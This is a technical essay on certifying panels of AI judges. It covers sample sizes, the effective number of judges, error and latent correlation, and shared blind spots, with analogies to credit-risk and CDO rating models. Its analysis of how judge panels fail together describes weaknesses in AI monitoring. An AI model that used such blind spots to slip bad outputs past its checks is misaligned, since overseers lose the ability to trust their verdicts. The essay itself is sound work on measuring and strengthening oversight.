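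The required bound depends on what the certificate guarantees. If 5% of outputs are bad and the judges pass every good one, then to guarantee that at most 0.1% of passed outputs are bad, the joint failure rate must be 1.9% or less. Testing the panel on 157 bad outputs with no joint failures would establish this, and finding that many bad outputs would take about 3,100 labels. The developer could instead label 2,995 outputs that the panel passed, which would support the same guarantee if none were bad. The two methods need about the same number of labels, but the second doesn't show which judges fail together, so it can't help the developer choose a better panel.

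Estimating every pattern of right and wrong verdicts takes far more data, because most of the 512 patterns nine judges can produce would never appear among 299 bad outputs. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) examines when there are enough labels to learn such patterns as a panel grows. On current benchmarks, it finds that simpler ways of combining verdicts often capture most of the useful information. Estimating every pattern becomes worthwhile only when few patterns remain unseen.

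### When the sample has a common cause

These numbers are valid only if bad outputs are independent of each other. In practice, a hundred bad outputs may come from one misunderstood instruction, and the panel may catch all of them or none. This correlation between outputs exists even if the panel has only one judge.

Banks have the same difficulty when they must estimate default rates for safe borrowers, such as governments or other banks, because years can pass without a default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper confidence bound as the estimate. For independent borrowers with no defaults, their formula is the one above.

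To allow for correlation, they assume that a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. The change in that value has a part *S* that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and a part of the borrower's own. If the long-run default rate is *p* and the asset correlation is ρ, the default rate in a year with a given *S* is

*p*(*S*) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ *S*) / √(1 − ρ)]

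where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound is the largest *p* for which the chance of so few defaults, averaged over good and bad years, is at least 5%. Pluto and Tasche set ρ to 12%, the lowest value in the international capital rules for corporate loans.

| Borrowers | Defaults in one year | 95% bound if independent | 95% bound at 12% asset correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0.37% | 1.31% |
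| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 800 | 3 | 0.97% | 3.42% |

A year without defaults may mean the borrowers are safe, or only that the year was good. With correlation, the 800 borrowers provide about as much evidence as 227 independent ones. Adding borrowers from the same year helps less than it seems to, because they all share the same economy. More years of data help a great deal. When Pluto and Tasche assumed five years without a default, with only weak correlation between years, the bound for the 800 borrowers fell from 1.31% to 0.16%.

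The same remedy applies to AI outputs, though there is no reason to expect the correlation between them to be exactly 12%. Three hundred bad outputs from many weeks, users and kinds of task are better evidence than 300 from one afternoon's run.

Pluto and Tasche also get more from scarce data by assuming that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly. The best grade is then no riskier than the grades below it, so an upper bound on the default rate calculated from all 800 borrowers also applies to the best 100. A similar ordering is certain for a panel that requires unanimity, because five judges can't all be wrong more often than any three of them are all wrong. An upper bound on how often three judges are all wrong therefore remains valid when two more join.

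The bound depends strongly on the confidence level. For the 800 correlated borrowers with no defaults, it is 0.15% at 50% confidence and 5.29% at 99.9%. Tasche (2013) reports in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* that many financial institutions had adopted upper bounds but often debated the right confidence level among themselves and with their supervisors. His alternative starts by treating every default rate as equally likely, which replaces the choice of confidence level with a starting assumption. An AI certificate should at least state the confidence level it uses.

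### Subprime loans and a short run of good years

The rating agencies' short record on subprime mortgages also came from unusually good years. Large-scale subprime lending began only in the 1990s, and US house prices rose through most of the years that followed. Borrowers who fell behind could often sell the house or refinance, so many loans that would have defaulted in a falling market did not. The agencies therefore had data on many loans, but hardly any data from weak housing markets.

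Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) note in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* that when a new kind of asset had little history, rating agencies sometimes used adjusted default rates from other kinds. This is like testing an AI judge on another system's errors.

Luo and colleagues used simulation to test how a short history affects estimates from a frailty model, which allows for an unobserved common cause that raises many borrowers' risk at once. They generated 25 years of data on 2,800 firms and fitted the model to the whole period, then to the last ten years and the last five. With the full history, the model predicted that in the worst one case in a thousand, about 21% of the firms would default within five years. With ten years, the figure was 5.4 percentage points lower. With five, the common cause almost disappeared from the estimates, but the error in the worst cases was smaller than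 with ten. More data didn't always give a better estimate, because the result also depended on which years the data covered. In another test, they fitted the model to a lucky and an unlucky history for firms of the same underlying quality. The predicted worst-case default rate was 4.3 percentage points higher with the unlucky history.

They then applied the frailty model to 279 real CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004. For each, they calculated the share of the pool that could default in a scenario that an AAA tranche should survive. On average, the frailty model's figure was 12 percentage points above the rating agency's, so the AAA tranches should have been smaller by 12% of the pool. The difference was larger for a CDO called Independence I, where the agency's figure allowed 70.8% of the pool to be rated AAA and the frailty model's allowed 48.2%. The actual AAA tranche was 74.5% of the pool,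 and Fitch had cut its rating to BB by March 2009.

The frailty model had some success predicting downgrades. Among 103 CDOs backed by mortgages and other asset-backed securities, eight of the ten it classed as riskiest had lost their AAA rating by December 2008, compared with none of the five it classed as safest. It was much less informative about the 71 in its second-riskiest group, 46% of which lost the rating.

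However, we can't attribute all of the 12% to the agency's short data history. The frailty model used a longer history but was also a different model, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The hidden factor was also estimated from defaults by public companies, because no comparable history existed for mortgages. The study is better evidence that the agencies left out a common cause than of how much a longer mortgage record would have helped them.

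### Telling a blind spot from a near miss

A developer needs only one verdict from each judge on each output to measure how often the present panel fails. Predicting what further checks would catch is harder, because that depends on the outputs that fool a judge nearly every time. Han tested how much data this prediction needs, using two versions of a set of 4,000 simulated bad outputs. In the first, 10% of the outputs fooled the judge every time, so the share of good outputs among those passed could not rise above 0.91, as in the earlier example of a blind spot. In the second, the same 10% fooled the judge 97% of the time, so enough checks would eventually catch them all and the ceiling was 1.00.

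With five verdicts on each output, the two versions looked almost the same, because an output that fools the judge 97% of the time still passes all five checks in 86% of cases. It passes all 50 checks in only 22% of cases, and with 50 verdicts Han's estimate of the blind spot was 10% in the first version and zero in the second. Measuring the error correlation took far fewer verdicts. Two per output gave an estimate of 0.274 against a true value of 0.30, and three or more gave almost exact estimates.

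Fifty verdicts on each of 4,000 outputs make 200,000 verdicts, but the developer still labels each output only once. The developer can stop running a judge on an output once the judge rejects it, because that output is not in the judge's blind spot. Repeated verdicts from one judge reveal only that judge's blind spots, so to find a shared one, the developer has to repeat the test with every judge and look for outputs that none of them ever rejects.

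### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Human labels are the main expense, so one way to save money is to have another AI model supply most of the labels and have people check a few. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, averages the model's scores over a large sample, then corrects that average by the typical gap between human and model scores on a small sample. The corrected average is unbiased even if the model's scores are biased.

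Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how far any such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed. For right-or-wrong scores on randomly drawn outputs, that number falls at best to a fraction 1 − *r*² of the original, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right, then *r*² is at most one half. AI labels can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI labels the developer collects.

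This condition is easy to meet when the system is good. If 95% of a system's outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time and provides no information. A more realistic judge might miss half of the bad outputs and wrongly reject an equal number of good ones. It also agrees with the truth 95% of the time, but *r*² is only 0.22, so a developer who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need about 776 with it.

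In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a knowledge test and a chat benchmark, yes-or-no judgements could at best have reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities saved somewhat more. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.

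Later work is compatible with this limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions in which a corrected AI judge gives more precise results than the human labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using when *r*² is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2. At 0.4, the developer still needs 60% of the human labels. Arawjo also demonstrates that skipping the correction can produce a significant result that is entirely false, even when researchers combine several judges and confirm "substantial agreement" with people.

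The saving is probably smaller still for joint failures. When a panel must be unanimous to accept an output, these failures occur only among outputs that every judge accepted. Another AI model is likely to accept most of those outputs too, for the same reasons, so its labels do little to identify the bad ones, and human labels are most useful there.

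## Measuring how often two judges make the same mistake

A developer can compare the judges with each other using only a table of their verdicts and trusted labels. The developer marks each verdict as right or wrong to get each judge's error record, then computes the error correlation φ for every pair of records. A panel of three has three such correlations, and a panel of nine has 36. Their average gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

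### From error records to an effective number

Kohli followed this procedure with nine judges and 1,000 items. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were wrong on 317 and 324 items respectively. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 103 items. The correlation between their errors was 0.603, which means both were wrong on about 234. This was the highest correlation among the 36 pairs of judges. The lowest was 0.161 and the average was 0.391.

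For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ̄, the formula is

effective number of judges = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄]

For these nine judges it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for respondents who resemble each other. It can be derived for judges from the fraction of the panel that is wrong on each item. If each of *k* judges errs on a share *p* of items, and their errors are independent, this fraction has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. Correlated judges tend to err on the same items, which makes the variance 1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄ times as large. A panel of *n* independent judges would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting this equal to the correlated panel's variance and solving for *n* gives the formula.

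Each additional judge adds less than the one before. At an average correlation of 0.391, three judges are worth 1.69 independent ones and five are worth 1.96. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.391, or 2.56, independent judges. Li and colleagues' panel of 32, which was worth about two votes, fits this pattern.

The correlation can understate how much two judges' errors overlap when the judges differ in quality. Suppose one judge misses 2% of bad outputs and another misses 20%, including all the ones the first misses. The correlation φ is only 0.29, because the first judge catches most of the outputs the second misses. A developer should therefore also count the misses each pair shares.

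Kohli's estimate stabilized after only 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. If each judge misses only 5% of bad outputs, 300 bad outputs contain about 15 misses per judge, and the correlation depends on a handful of shared ones. The developer can estimate the resulting uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and recomputing the effective number each time. For the nine judges, 95% of the results fell between 2.07 and 2.31. This range accounts for chance in the choice of items, but not for a change of judges or task.

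### Why agreement is not enough

Developers often report their judges' agreement rate, which they can compute without labels. But this rate includes both shared errors and shared correct answers. Two independent judges who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two judges who are each right on 70% also agree on 82% if both are right on 61% and both are wrong on 21%. The correlation between the judges' errors is zero for the first pair and 0.57 for the second.

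In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had three judges from different developers decide whether AI reviewers had found them. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 cases, and the researchers describe the process as highly self-consistent. They compared the judges' verdicts with a human annotator's on one paper. Three independent judges who each err 2.2% of the time would be unanimous in 93.5% of cases. The rate would be the same if they also shared a blind spot that pulled them towards the same wrong verdict in a tenth of cases, as long as each independently departed from that verdict 2.2% of the time. The agreement rate therefore can't confirm that the verdicts are accurate, though they may well be, since checking whether a review mentions a known error is fairly easy.

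A better measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose one called CAPA, for models that answer multiple-choice questions, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two independent models would produce if they gave the right option the same average probability as the real models and divided the rest evenly among the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when the two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 when they agree completely.

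Unlike φ, CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer. It also uses the models' probabilities, which avoids exaggerating small differences. A model that is 51% sure of one option and a model that is 49% sure of it would choose differently, although they hardly disagree. For judges that only accept or reject and that err equally often, CAPA without probabilities is the same as φ.

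### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's study, which appeared in May 2026, used nine judges from seven model families: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On two of the test sets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. For all three sets, the label treated as correct was the majority view of 100 people. On a fourth set, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two replies.

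To measure how much the correlation hurt the panels' performance, Kohli simulated panels whose members made the same kinds of error as the real judges, at the same rates, but independently. Because some items are harder than others, the simulation for the three language sets used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot.

| Test set (1,000 items each) | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Accuracy if errors were independent |
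|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one on the language sets, and 7 points less accurate on RewardBench. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. Six of the nine judges each lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI, and removing Gemini raised it by 1.3 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

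The effective number hardly changes between test sets, although the panel's accuracy rises from 72% to 93%. It measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a developer also needs the error rates to know how reliable the panel is.

On MNLI, all nine judges chose the same label for 319 items. That label was right on 290 items and wrong on 29, an error rate of 9.1%. For independent judges of the same quality, the rate would have been about 0.02%. All nine judges were also wrong on another 22 items, for a total of 51, but on those they were split between the two wrong labels. Someone who looked only at disagreement would have assumed that some judge was probably right on those 22.

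Some of the 51 errors are debatable, but ambiguity doesn't explain everything. Thirty-six came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and for 43% of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label that counted as correct. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. The judges also shared a tendency to label items as contradictions when they weren't, which accounted for 26 of the 51 errors.

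Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same items. That comparison favours people, because the correct label is by definition the one that most of them chose. In the simulation, differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap on MNLI, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that is easy for people can be hard for every model. Some of the correlation may therefore still come from difficult items, though the certificate would be equally wrong whether or not it does.

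Choosing judges from different families helped very little. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined two families: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Family mattered somewhat more on RewardBench, where correlations were 0.109 higher within families than across them.

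Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli's explanation is that models that reason alike also reach the same wrong conclusions.

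All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025 and are weaker than today's strongest models, so a current panel may not also be worth 2.18 independent judges. In a newer study, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges, mostly newer but small models, decide whether computer programs were correct. Their average correlation was 0.28, and the seven were worth 2.61 independent judges. That is somewhat better than Kohli's panel, but the task was also different.

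### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examines why language models make the same mistakes, with data on more than 350 of them. Most of the data come from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

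The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it isn't an error correlation. For judges that can only accept or reject, it would always be 100%, since there is only one wrong verdict. It is most relevant to a judge that works out its own answer and checks the output against it, because that judge passes a wrong answer whenever its own answer is the same.

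The researchers simulated judges of this kind, using the most accurate model from each developer. Each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong. The researchers therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it will assess.

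Two judges can easily share more mistakes than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Wrong labels in the answer key can also inflate the rate of shared mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. On one question all 37 gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did, because the test itself was flawed.

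Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard. Apart from these effects, pairs of accurate models agreed most. Such traits explained only a third to three-fifths of the variation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection between them. A developer who put both on a panel for diversity would have gained almost nothing, and could have discovered this only by testing them.

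Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing reference answers. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%.

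Judges also favored similar models from other developers, so excluding judges made by the developer of the system under test doesn't fully remove the bias. The study found a correlation, which doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody can do this reliably.

Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Two separate studies found the trend, but the models they tested are now old, so it may have changed.

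Judges' errors can become more correlated even as shared errors become rarer, because better models make fewer errors overall. If two judges each miss 30% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 15%. If two better judges each miss 10% and the correlation is 0.6, both miss the same 6.4%. The better panel is safer, but its second judge catches only 36% of what the first misses, compared with 49% in the weaker panel. As models improve, a developer may therefore see every judge make fewer errors but get less protection from using several.

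### Moody's diversity score

Moody's had been using the same idea to rate CDOs since 1996, when Cifuentes and O'Connor introduced the binomial expansion technique. The technique replaced the real pool with an imaginary one of fewer bonds, all identical and independent. The number of bonds in the imaginary pool was the diversity score. Because those bonds were independent, analysts could use the binomial formula to calculate the chance of each possible number of defaults, then work out what each tranche would lose.

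Gluck and Remeza (2000) give an explicit formula for the score in *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs*. If *n* bonds have equal sizes and default probabilities, and every pair has the same default correlation ρ, then

diversity score = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

This is the formula for the effective number of judges, with bonds in place of judges and defaults in place of errors.

The derivation is the same too. In *Credit risk assessment of fixed income portfolios*, Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes compare a real pool of *n* bonds with correlation ρ to an imaginary pool of *D* independent bonds. Both pools have total value *W*, and each bond defaults with probability *p* and then pays nothing. The expected loss is *Wp* for both pools. The variance of the loss is *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n* for the real pool and *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*D* for the imaginary one. The diversity score is the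 value of *D* that makes the two variances equal. Fifty bonds with a correlation of 0.1836, for example, have a score of 5.

In practice, Moody's analysts calculated a pool's diversity score from a table instead of starting from a correlation, according to *CDO rating methodology* (Fender and Kiff, 2004). They sorted the borrowers into 33 industries and looked up a score for each industry based on how many borrowers it had. An industry with one borrower scored 1, with two 1.5, with three 2, with four 2.3 and with six 3. Borrowers with smaller than average loans counted for less. The diversity score was the sum over all industries, so a pool of sixty equal bonds, with six in each of ten industries, scored 30.

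Moody's table counted six bonds from companies in the same industry as three independent bonds, which implies a default correlation of 0.20 under the formula. It counted three bonds as two, which implies 0.25. The errors of Kohli's nine judges were more strongly correlated, at 0.391.

The table implied no correlation between bonds in different industries. Even a small correlation would have made the score much lower, because most pairs of bonds in a diversified pool come from different industries. In the pool of 60, 1,620 of the 1,770 pairs do. If those pairs had a correlation of 0.04, the score would fall from 30 to 14. Moody's recognised that a recession affects all industries, but it allowed for this by raising the assumed default rates and did not change the score.

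The explicit formula came into use in 2000 for CDOs backed by other securities, such as tranches of mortgage or credit card pools. It required a correlation for every pair, but there were too few defaults to measure any. Gluck and Remeza explain that the figures came from discussions with Moody's specialists and "a considerable degree of common sense". The assumed correlations were as high as 40% but rarely exceeded 15% for investment-grade securities. Moody's treated most sectors as independent, apart from groups such as consumer loans and mortgages. Duffie and Gârleanu (2001), in *Risk and Valuation of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, called the lack of data on default correlation the weakest link in CDO analysis.

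The equivalent shortcut for AI judges would be to count how many companies they come from. That could be badly misleading, because in Kohli's results the judges in each of the most correlated pairs came from different companies. A developer with labelled outputs can measure the correlations directly instead.

A correct diversity score describes only the average loss and its spread. The next section explains why correlations between pairs don't determine how often everything fails at once. Under one model of how the defaults are linked, Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes put the chance of losing at least 80% of their 50-bond pool at almost 5%, compared with 2% for the five independent bonds that replaced it. Fender and Kiff also found that the technique underestimated losses on senior tranches. Moody's tried to compensate by multiplying the assumed default rate by up to 1.5, which was more than enough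 in most of Fender and Kiff's examples. Moody's later introduced a version that kept some correlation among the representative bonds, which raised the estimated chance of heavy losses.

### When one more vote would change the result

An average over all items can also hide the value of a particular judge. Shu raised this objection in August 2026 after replacing one of the seven judges in the programming test with a check that ran 20% of the available tests on each program. The full set of tests determined whether a program was correct. When Shu replaced a randomly chosen judge, the effective number fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

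All of the improvement came from programs on which the panel split four to three, because under majority rule replacing one of seven votes can't change any other result. These were 16% of the 3,241 programs, and accuracy on them rose by 11.2 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the effective number would have concluded that the check was useless.

However, the check had an unusual advantage because it used some of the same tests that defined a correct program. It could therefore never reject a correct program, whereas the judges often did. The check alone (87.6% accurate) and the best single judge (87.2%) were also more accurate than any version of the panel.

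Close votes also accounted for only 199 of the original panel's 569 errors. The other 370 had majorities of at least five to two, which no single replacement could overturn. The pattern was similar for Kohli's panel, which split five to four on 116 MNLI items and was wrong on 62 of them, slightly more than half. Because MNLI has three labels, one replacement could also change the result of a few other vote splits. Including those, close votes covered 161 items and 86 of the panel's 280 errors. Replacing one judge with a perfect one could therefore have raised accuracy from 72.0% to at most 80.6%, far below the 94% that independent judges would have reached.

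Shu's objection is therefore correct about the choice of a new judge, but most of the errors in both studies came from several judges being wrong together. The objection also applies differently to a panel that must be unanimous to accept an output, because one more judge could have blocked any bad output that got through. A developer can measure a new judge's value to such a panel by running it on the bad outputs that every current judge accepted and counting the share it rejects.

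## Estimating the chance that every judge fails at once

When a panel must be unanimous to accept an output, its certificate depends on how often all the judges fail at once. In a good panel, this may be too rare to measure with the labels a developer can afford. Credit analysts had the same difficulty with losses on senior tranches, so they calculated the chance of such losses from how often each borrower defaults and how strongly pairs of borrowers are linked, which seemed easier to estimate. Their standard formula was the Gaussian copula, which researchers have since applied to language models. The formula's weakness is that two panels can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair of judges, yet fail together at very different rates.

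### How the single-factor Gaussian copula works

A copula is a function that combines separate failure probabilities into one joint distribution. The Gaussian copula does this with hidden variables that follow the normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses it to model the errors of language models.

Every judge has a hidden score on every item, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. The judge's error rate *p* sets the threshold. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a threshold of −1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below −1.28 in 10% of cases. In the single-factor version, judge *j*'s score has two parts:

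*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

All judges share *U*, which can be read as how easy the item is. The other part, ξⱼ, is specific to judge *j*. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between any two judges' hidden scores. If ρ is 0, the judges err independently, and if it is 1, judges with equal error rates always err together.

Once *U* is fixed, nothing else links the judges. Each of them errs on the item with probability

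α(*U*) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ *U*) / √(1 − ρ)]

This is Pluto and Tasche's formula for the default rate in a good or bad year, applied to judges. The chance that all *k* judges fail together is the average of α(*U*)*ᵏ* over all items, E[α(*U*)*ᵏ*]. Han's model takes the same kind of average, but with a beta distribution instead of this curve. If the judges have different error rates, the product of their separate probabilities replaces α(*U*)*ᵏ* in the average.

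If nine judges each err on 10% of items, with a latent correlation of 0.54, each has a 3% chance of erring on an item of average difficulty, and all nine practically never err on it together. On an item two standard deviations harder than average, each judge has a 61% chance of erring, and the chance that all nine err is 1.2%. At three standard deviations, these chances are 91% and 45%. Such hard items are rare, and the nine judges err together on 0.29% of all items.

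### How the formula reached CDOs

According to *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek built the first model of this kind in finance between 1987 and 1991. J.P. Morgan used the same structure in CreditMetrics, a 1997 system for measuring credit risk. Both models covered a single period, such as a year, and ignored when a borrower defaulted within it.

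David Li, who had trained as an actuary and statistician, removed this limit. Actuaries were already using copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's chance of dying. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated a company's default like a death and used a copula to link companies' survival times. In one of his examples, a contract pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. The contract is worth about 58 cents if defaults are independent and 16 cents if the companies always default together.

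Li acknowledged that knowing how likely each company is to default does not determine how likely they are to default together. He wrote that the problem of finding the joint distribution "has no unique solution". The Gaussian copula was a convenient choice among many, and it matched what CreditMetrics already did.

To value a CDO with the single-factor version, an analyst fixes *U*, which now stands for the state of the economy. Defaults are then independent, so the chance of each possible number of defaults and the loss to each tranche are easy to calculate. The analyst repeats this for other values of *U* and averages the results. Much of the method's appeal was its speed. Investment banks needed to update their hedges daily, and MacKenzie and Spears describe one bank where the necessary simulations took more than forty hours without such a shortcut.

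### Error correlation is not latent correlation

The copula uses the correlation between the judges' hidden scores. This is usually much higher than the error correlation φ, which is calculated only from whether each judge was right or wrong and so loses some of the information in the scores. For example, a difficult item may lower both judges' scores, but if only one score falls below its judge's threshold, the record shows a disagreement.

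A developer can estimate the latent correlation of two judges from their error rates and the share of items that both got wrong. The estimate is the value of ρ at which the copula reproduces that share. If two judges each err on 10% of items and err together on 3.5%, their error correlation is 0.278 and their latent correlation is 0.54.

The relation between the latent correlation and the error correlation, φ, also depends on the error rate. At a latent correlation of 0.5, φ is 0.32 for judges that are wrong 30% of the time, 0.25 at 10% and 0.12 at 1%. A developer who replaces weak judges with more accurate ones may therefore see φ fall and conclude that the new judges are more diverse, even though the latent correlation hasn't changed.

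Using the error correlation in place of the latent correlation makes a panel look far safer than it is. If the developer of the nine-judge panel enters 0.278 into the copula instead of 0.54, the predicted joint failure rate drops from 0.29% to 0.012%, a factor of 24. Chen admits making this mistake in an earlier version of a study of 67 language models. On a set of mathematics problems, the models' average error correlation was 0.53 and their average latent correlation was 0.78. The predicted joint failure rate was 0.16% with the error correlation and 2.1% with the latent correlation.

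The same mistake was possible in credit modeling. Li used asset correlation, the correlation between changes in the value of companies' assets, as the parameter of his copula. In his example, an asset correlation of 0.1 between two companies produces a default correlation of only 0.021 over six months.

*Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model* (Frye, 2008) examines a further problem with asset correlation, which risk managers usually inferred from share prices. Asset correlation belongs in the copula only if companies default exactly when their assets are worth less than their debts. In practice, some default for lack of cash, while others survive because a lender is patient. When Frye estimated the correlation from actual defaults, the data ruled out any uniform value above 10.8%. The asset correlations in common use were higher, so managers who used them had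 been overstating the risk. Frye complained that they checked their default rates against history but not how often borrowers defaulted together.

A developer could repeat this with AI judges by taking the correlation from their numerical scores. Apollo Research's correlations of up to 0.78, for example, are between judges' errors on a severity score. They may differ from the latent correlation behind decisions to accept or reject, which the developer has to estimate from the cases where judges reach the wrong verdict together.

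### Why the pairs cannot settle it

Knowing the exact correlation between every pair of judges is not enough to determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen proves this with a table of four items and three judges.

| Item | Judges that are wrong in panel A | Judges that are wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | First |
| 2 | First and second | Second |
| 3 | First and third | Third |
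| 4 | Second and third | All three |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on two of the four items, and any two judges are both wrong on exactly one. The correlation between any two judges' errors is therefore zero, so an analyst who looked only at pairs would assume the judges were independent and expect all three to be wrong on one item in eight. In fact, all three are never wrong on the same item in panel A, but they are all wrong on one item in four in panel B.

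The same thing can happen with realistic figures. Suppose nine judges each err on 10% of items, and 3% of items fool all of them every time. On the other 97%, each judge errs independently 7.2% of the time. Any two judges then err together on 3.5% of items, which gives an error correlation of 0.278. A beta distribution of difficulty or a Gaussian copula can match both the error rate and the correlation. The table gives the joint failure rate under each assumption, with independent errors for comparison.

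| Judges | Independent errors | Beta distribution | Gaussian copula | 3% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.65% | 0.76% | 3.0% |
| 9 | one in a billion | 0.19% | 0.29% | 3.0% |

The last three columns start from the same pairs but differ widely at nine judges. If the blind spot is real, relying on the copula will understate the joint failure rate by a factor of 10, and relying on the beta distribution will understate it by a factor of 16.

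The pairwise error rates do provide an upper limit, because all nine judges cannot err together on more items than any two of them do. In this example, the joint failure rate could be anything from zero to 3.5%. A cautious developer could certify the panel at 3.5%, but the other seven judges would do nothing to lower that figure.

The developer can settle the question quickly by counting the items on which all nine judges fail. Among 300 items, there would be about nine if the blind spot exists, and about one or none if either smooth curve is right. The developer already needs the same labelled table to measure the correlations, so the count needs no extra data. The copula is needed only when joint failures are too rare to count, which is also when its assumption about the hardest items is hardest to check.

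### A close fit with twelve models

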